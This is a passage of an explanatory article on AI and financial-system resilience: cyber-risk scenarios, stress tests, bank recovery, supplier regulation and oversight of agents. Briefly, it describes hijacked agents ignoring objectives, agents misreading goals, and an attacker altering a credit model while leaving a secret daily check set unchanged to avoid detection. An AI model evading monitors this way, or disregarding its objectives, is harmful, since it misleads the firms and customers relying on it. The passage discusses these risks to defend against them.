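Breeden also raised the possibility of giving trading agents objectives that include the public interest, which Project Logos could explore in its simulated market. An agent told not to worsen a crash might keep shares that other funds were selling, even if its own customers lost money. Few firms would give their agents such an objective unless their competitors had to do the same. A compromised agent might ignore the objective.

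### Testing several failures at once

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) treats AI-assisted cyberattacks as a more immediate danger than trading agents. In a survey done before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents named cyberattack as one of the five biggest risks to the British financial system. The Financial Policy Committee, which produces the report, set out three scenarios.

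In the best scenario, defenders find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, but firms still suffer outages because they have to install so many hurried repairs. In the middle scenario, large firms protect themselves, but an attack or a precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once. In the worst scenario, unfixed weaknesses pile up, attackers exploit the same ones at several firms and suppliers, and the suppliers can't help all their customers at once.

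The number of repairs had already grown by the spring. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to its maintainers. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but checking them also takes time.

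Testing banks one at a time can miss the danger of simultaneous failures. Suppose each of five banks would need £3 billion in cash to get through an outage, has £2 billion of its own, and could safely lend £250 million to another bank. Any bank tested alone passes, because the other four can lend it the missing £1 billion. If three suffer the outage together, they need £9 billion but have only £6 billion. The other two can lend them £500 million, which leaves them £2.5 billion short.

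Breeden wants authorities to treat disruption at several firms as more likely than they have in the past. The Bank of England is adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests and expects to put more weight on failures that spread through technology suppliers. Members of the AI Consortium also suggested war games, in which people act out their decisions in a simulated crisis. These would probably be better than a spreadsheet at revealing whether people know who is allowed to use the kill switch.

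A stress test is useful only if somebody acts on the result. The banks in the example could hold more cash or arrange emergency loans from the central bank. If their test showed that all five depended on the same supplier, they could fund an alternative, but each would want the others to pay for it.

### Getting a bank running again

When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance protects most customers, and large banks issue debt that can absorb losses and keep their services running. Breeden asked whether banks need similar arrangements for a cyberattack.

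A backup system must not share the main system's weaknesses. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being out of action on the day of an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. But if half of the main system's failures come from a login service that the backup also uses, the chance of losing both is at least 0.5%, or 50 times as high. Even a backup at a different cloud company can fail along with the main system if the same administrator's password opens both.

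Many bank backups copy every change within seconds so that they can take over without losing payments. This means they also copy an attacker's changes. An isolated backup that the bank updates once a night is safer, but after switching to it, the bank has to reconstruct the day's transactions.

The safest way to restart is a bare-metal rebuild, in which staff start with empty machines in an isolated environment, install trusted software, and then load clean data. It is hard to know which data are clean. If an intruder entered 60 days ago and the bank keeps backups for only 30 days, every backup may be compromised. A bank that handles 2 million payments a day and restores a five-day-old backup must recover or re-enter 10 million payments.

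Customers need cash and wages in the meantime, so another bank might provide a minimum service. Breeden's example was Ukraine's Power Banking programme, launched in 2022 to keep a shared network of branches open during power cuts. Customers of one bank can withdraw cash at another's branch. But unlike most power cuts, a cyberattack can damage records, so the second bank may not know how much money each customer has.

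A low withdrawal limit would reduce that problem. If the failed bank has 2 million customers and each may withdraw up to £100 a day, the second bank would advance at most £200 million a day, or £1 billion over five days. Somebody would have to guarantee the money in case the failed bank's records were wrong. Both banks would also need to agree the technical details long before an attack, and the arrangement would be useless if they shared the supplier that had failed.

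In July, the Bank of England was still considering whether to expect these stronger recovery plans from firms, and for which services. It also noted that smaller firms often lack the staff and money for cyber defence, which is an argument for tools that many firms can share. Such tools would be cheaper but would add another common point of failure.

### When nobody sounds the alarm

Halting trading does not fix a credit model that an attacker has quietly altered, and no circuit breaker triggers because share prices have not moved. The model appears to work, so nobody presses the kill switch, and the backup contains the same altered model. Even with all six measures in place, the 50 lenders in the earlier example would keep making bad loans for eight weeks.

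Someone first has to detect that the model has changed. One member of the AI Consortium suggested that firms might need to monitor the separate parts of an AI system as it runs, because errors could become hard to spot in its output. A lender could also run the same set of old loan applications through its model every morning. If the predicted default rate for a group of them fell from 6% to 3% overnight without an announced update, the lender would know to stop and investigate. An attacker who knew which applications were in the set could leave the model's predictions for them unchanged, so the lender would have to keep the set secret and regularly replace some of the applications.

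The Bank's stress tests could include this kind of attack without telling participants the cause. That would measure how long firms take to notice the attack, as well as how quickly they recover.

### What already binds firms and their suppliers

DORA, a European Union law, has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their defences, report major incidents and report on their technology suppliers. Firms also need a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function. These duties apply whether or not the technology uses AI.

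DORA also gives European authorities direct oversight of suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic, ION and CrowdStrike were not on it. A bank that reaches a model through a listed cloud company has some indirect protection, but regulators can't tell from overseeing the cloud whether the model has changed.

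The authorities can inspect a listed supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate. The daily fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day. The authorities can only recommend changes to the supplier's security, but as a last resort national supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the service. Suspending a supplier that hundreds of banks rely on could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent, so supervisors would probably hesitate.

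Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties. Parliament created it in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates the suppliers it covers, which must then test their resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators. In July 2026 the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime into operation. It also asked how resilient important suppliers should be if they fall below the threshold for designation. A company like ION might be one of them.

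International guidance is not binding. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published on 10 June, offers firms a menu of 12 practices covering board responsibilities, the management of individual AI systems, human oversight, cyber risk and suppliers. Under the draft, larger and more connected firms should generally do more. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop the draft to address risks from frontier AI models, the most capable ones, but some of the practices would help with them.

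The consultation closed on 22 July. The FSB's list of respondents (2026) ranges from the American Bankers Association to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The board issued its final guidance on 15 October. It had strengthened its advice on agents, partly because of the responses and partly because more firms wanted to use agents, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

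The final version calls for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek approval. It also warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, and it no longer suggests that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". Dropping that suggestion is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to question an absurd instruction.

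Approval triggers work best when few actions set them off. If a bank run produces 10,000 suspicious withdrawals in an hour and each takes three minutes to check, the bank would need 500 people to keep up. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic for humans to approve everything agents do. The guidance also addresses firms individually, so a bank could follow all 12 practices and still use the same vulnerable model as its competitors.

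### Do agents need rules of their own?

The Financial Stability Board favours technology-neutral rules, which set a duty without naming the technology a firm uses to meet it. A rule that a bank must restore payments within a day applies after a flood, a faulty update or a hijacked agent, and nobody has to rewrite it when the technology changes. Neutral rules also prevent what could be considerable argument over whether a program counts as an agent, since surveys use the word loosely.

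Some members of the AI Consortium made a similar case in February, pointing out that long-standing principles, such as financial stability and consumer protection, apply whatever technology a firm uses. Some also asked whether AI trading poses any risk that older trading algorithms didn't. The Knight Capital case supports their scepticism, because ordinary software lost money quickly enough to need a kill switch.

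Other members replied that AI differs in scale and can behave differently when given the same input twice. The workshop on novel, high-impact uses of AI accepted that some of these uses may need their own controls, such as circuit breakers set in advance. Breeden also doubts that neutral rules will be enough, because the people who wrote them did not have autonomous agents in mind. Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, had already proposed changes including better circuit breakers, revised capital and liquidity requirements for banks, and labels on financial products that use AI (*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025).

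The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) takes a middle position, as Business Quarter describes it. The Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in systemically important work, and called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. That approach seems sensible, provided somebody measures how much authority agents have. A firm can change a setting from "recommend" to "act" in an afternoon, while new rules usually take years.

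The FCA's framework for agentic finance, which PYMNTS reported in October, might create new duties or only explain how existing ones apply to an agent's identity and authority.

For recovery, the neutral approach is better supported. Customers who can't get their wages don't care what caused the outage, and the incidents at ION, CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare, none of which involved AI, all called for much the same preparations. Payments are harder to fit into existing rules. The Bank of England's July report, drawing on work by the IMF, notes that payment systems need certain and predictable outcomes, while an AI system's choices involve probability. The Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

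Rules for banks also don't cover some of the agents that could harm banks. A bank can control its own agents, but a customer's agent belongs to the customer and runs on a technology company's model. Some financial institutions already restrict such agents' access to accounts, according to Business Quarter. This protects the bank from a hijacked agent, but it also gives the bank an excuse to block a legitimate agent that would move the customer's savings to a competitor.
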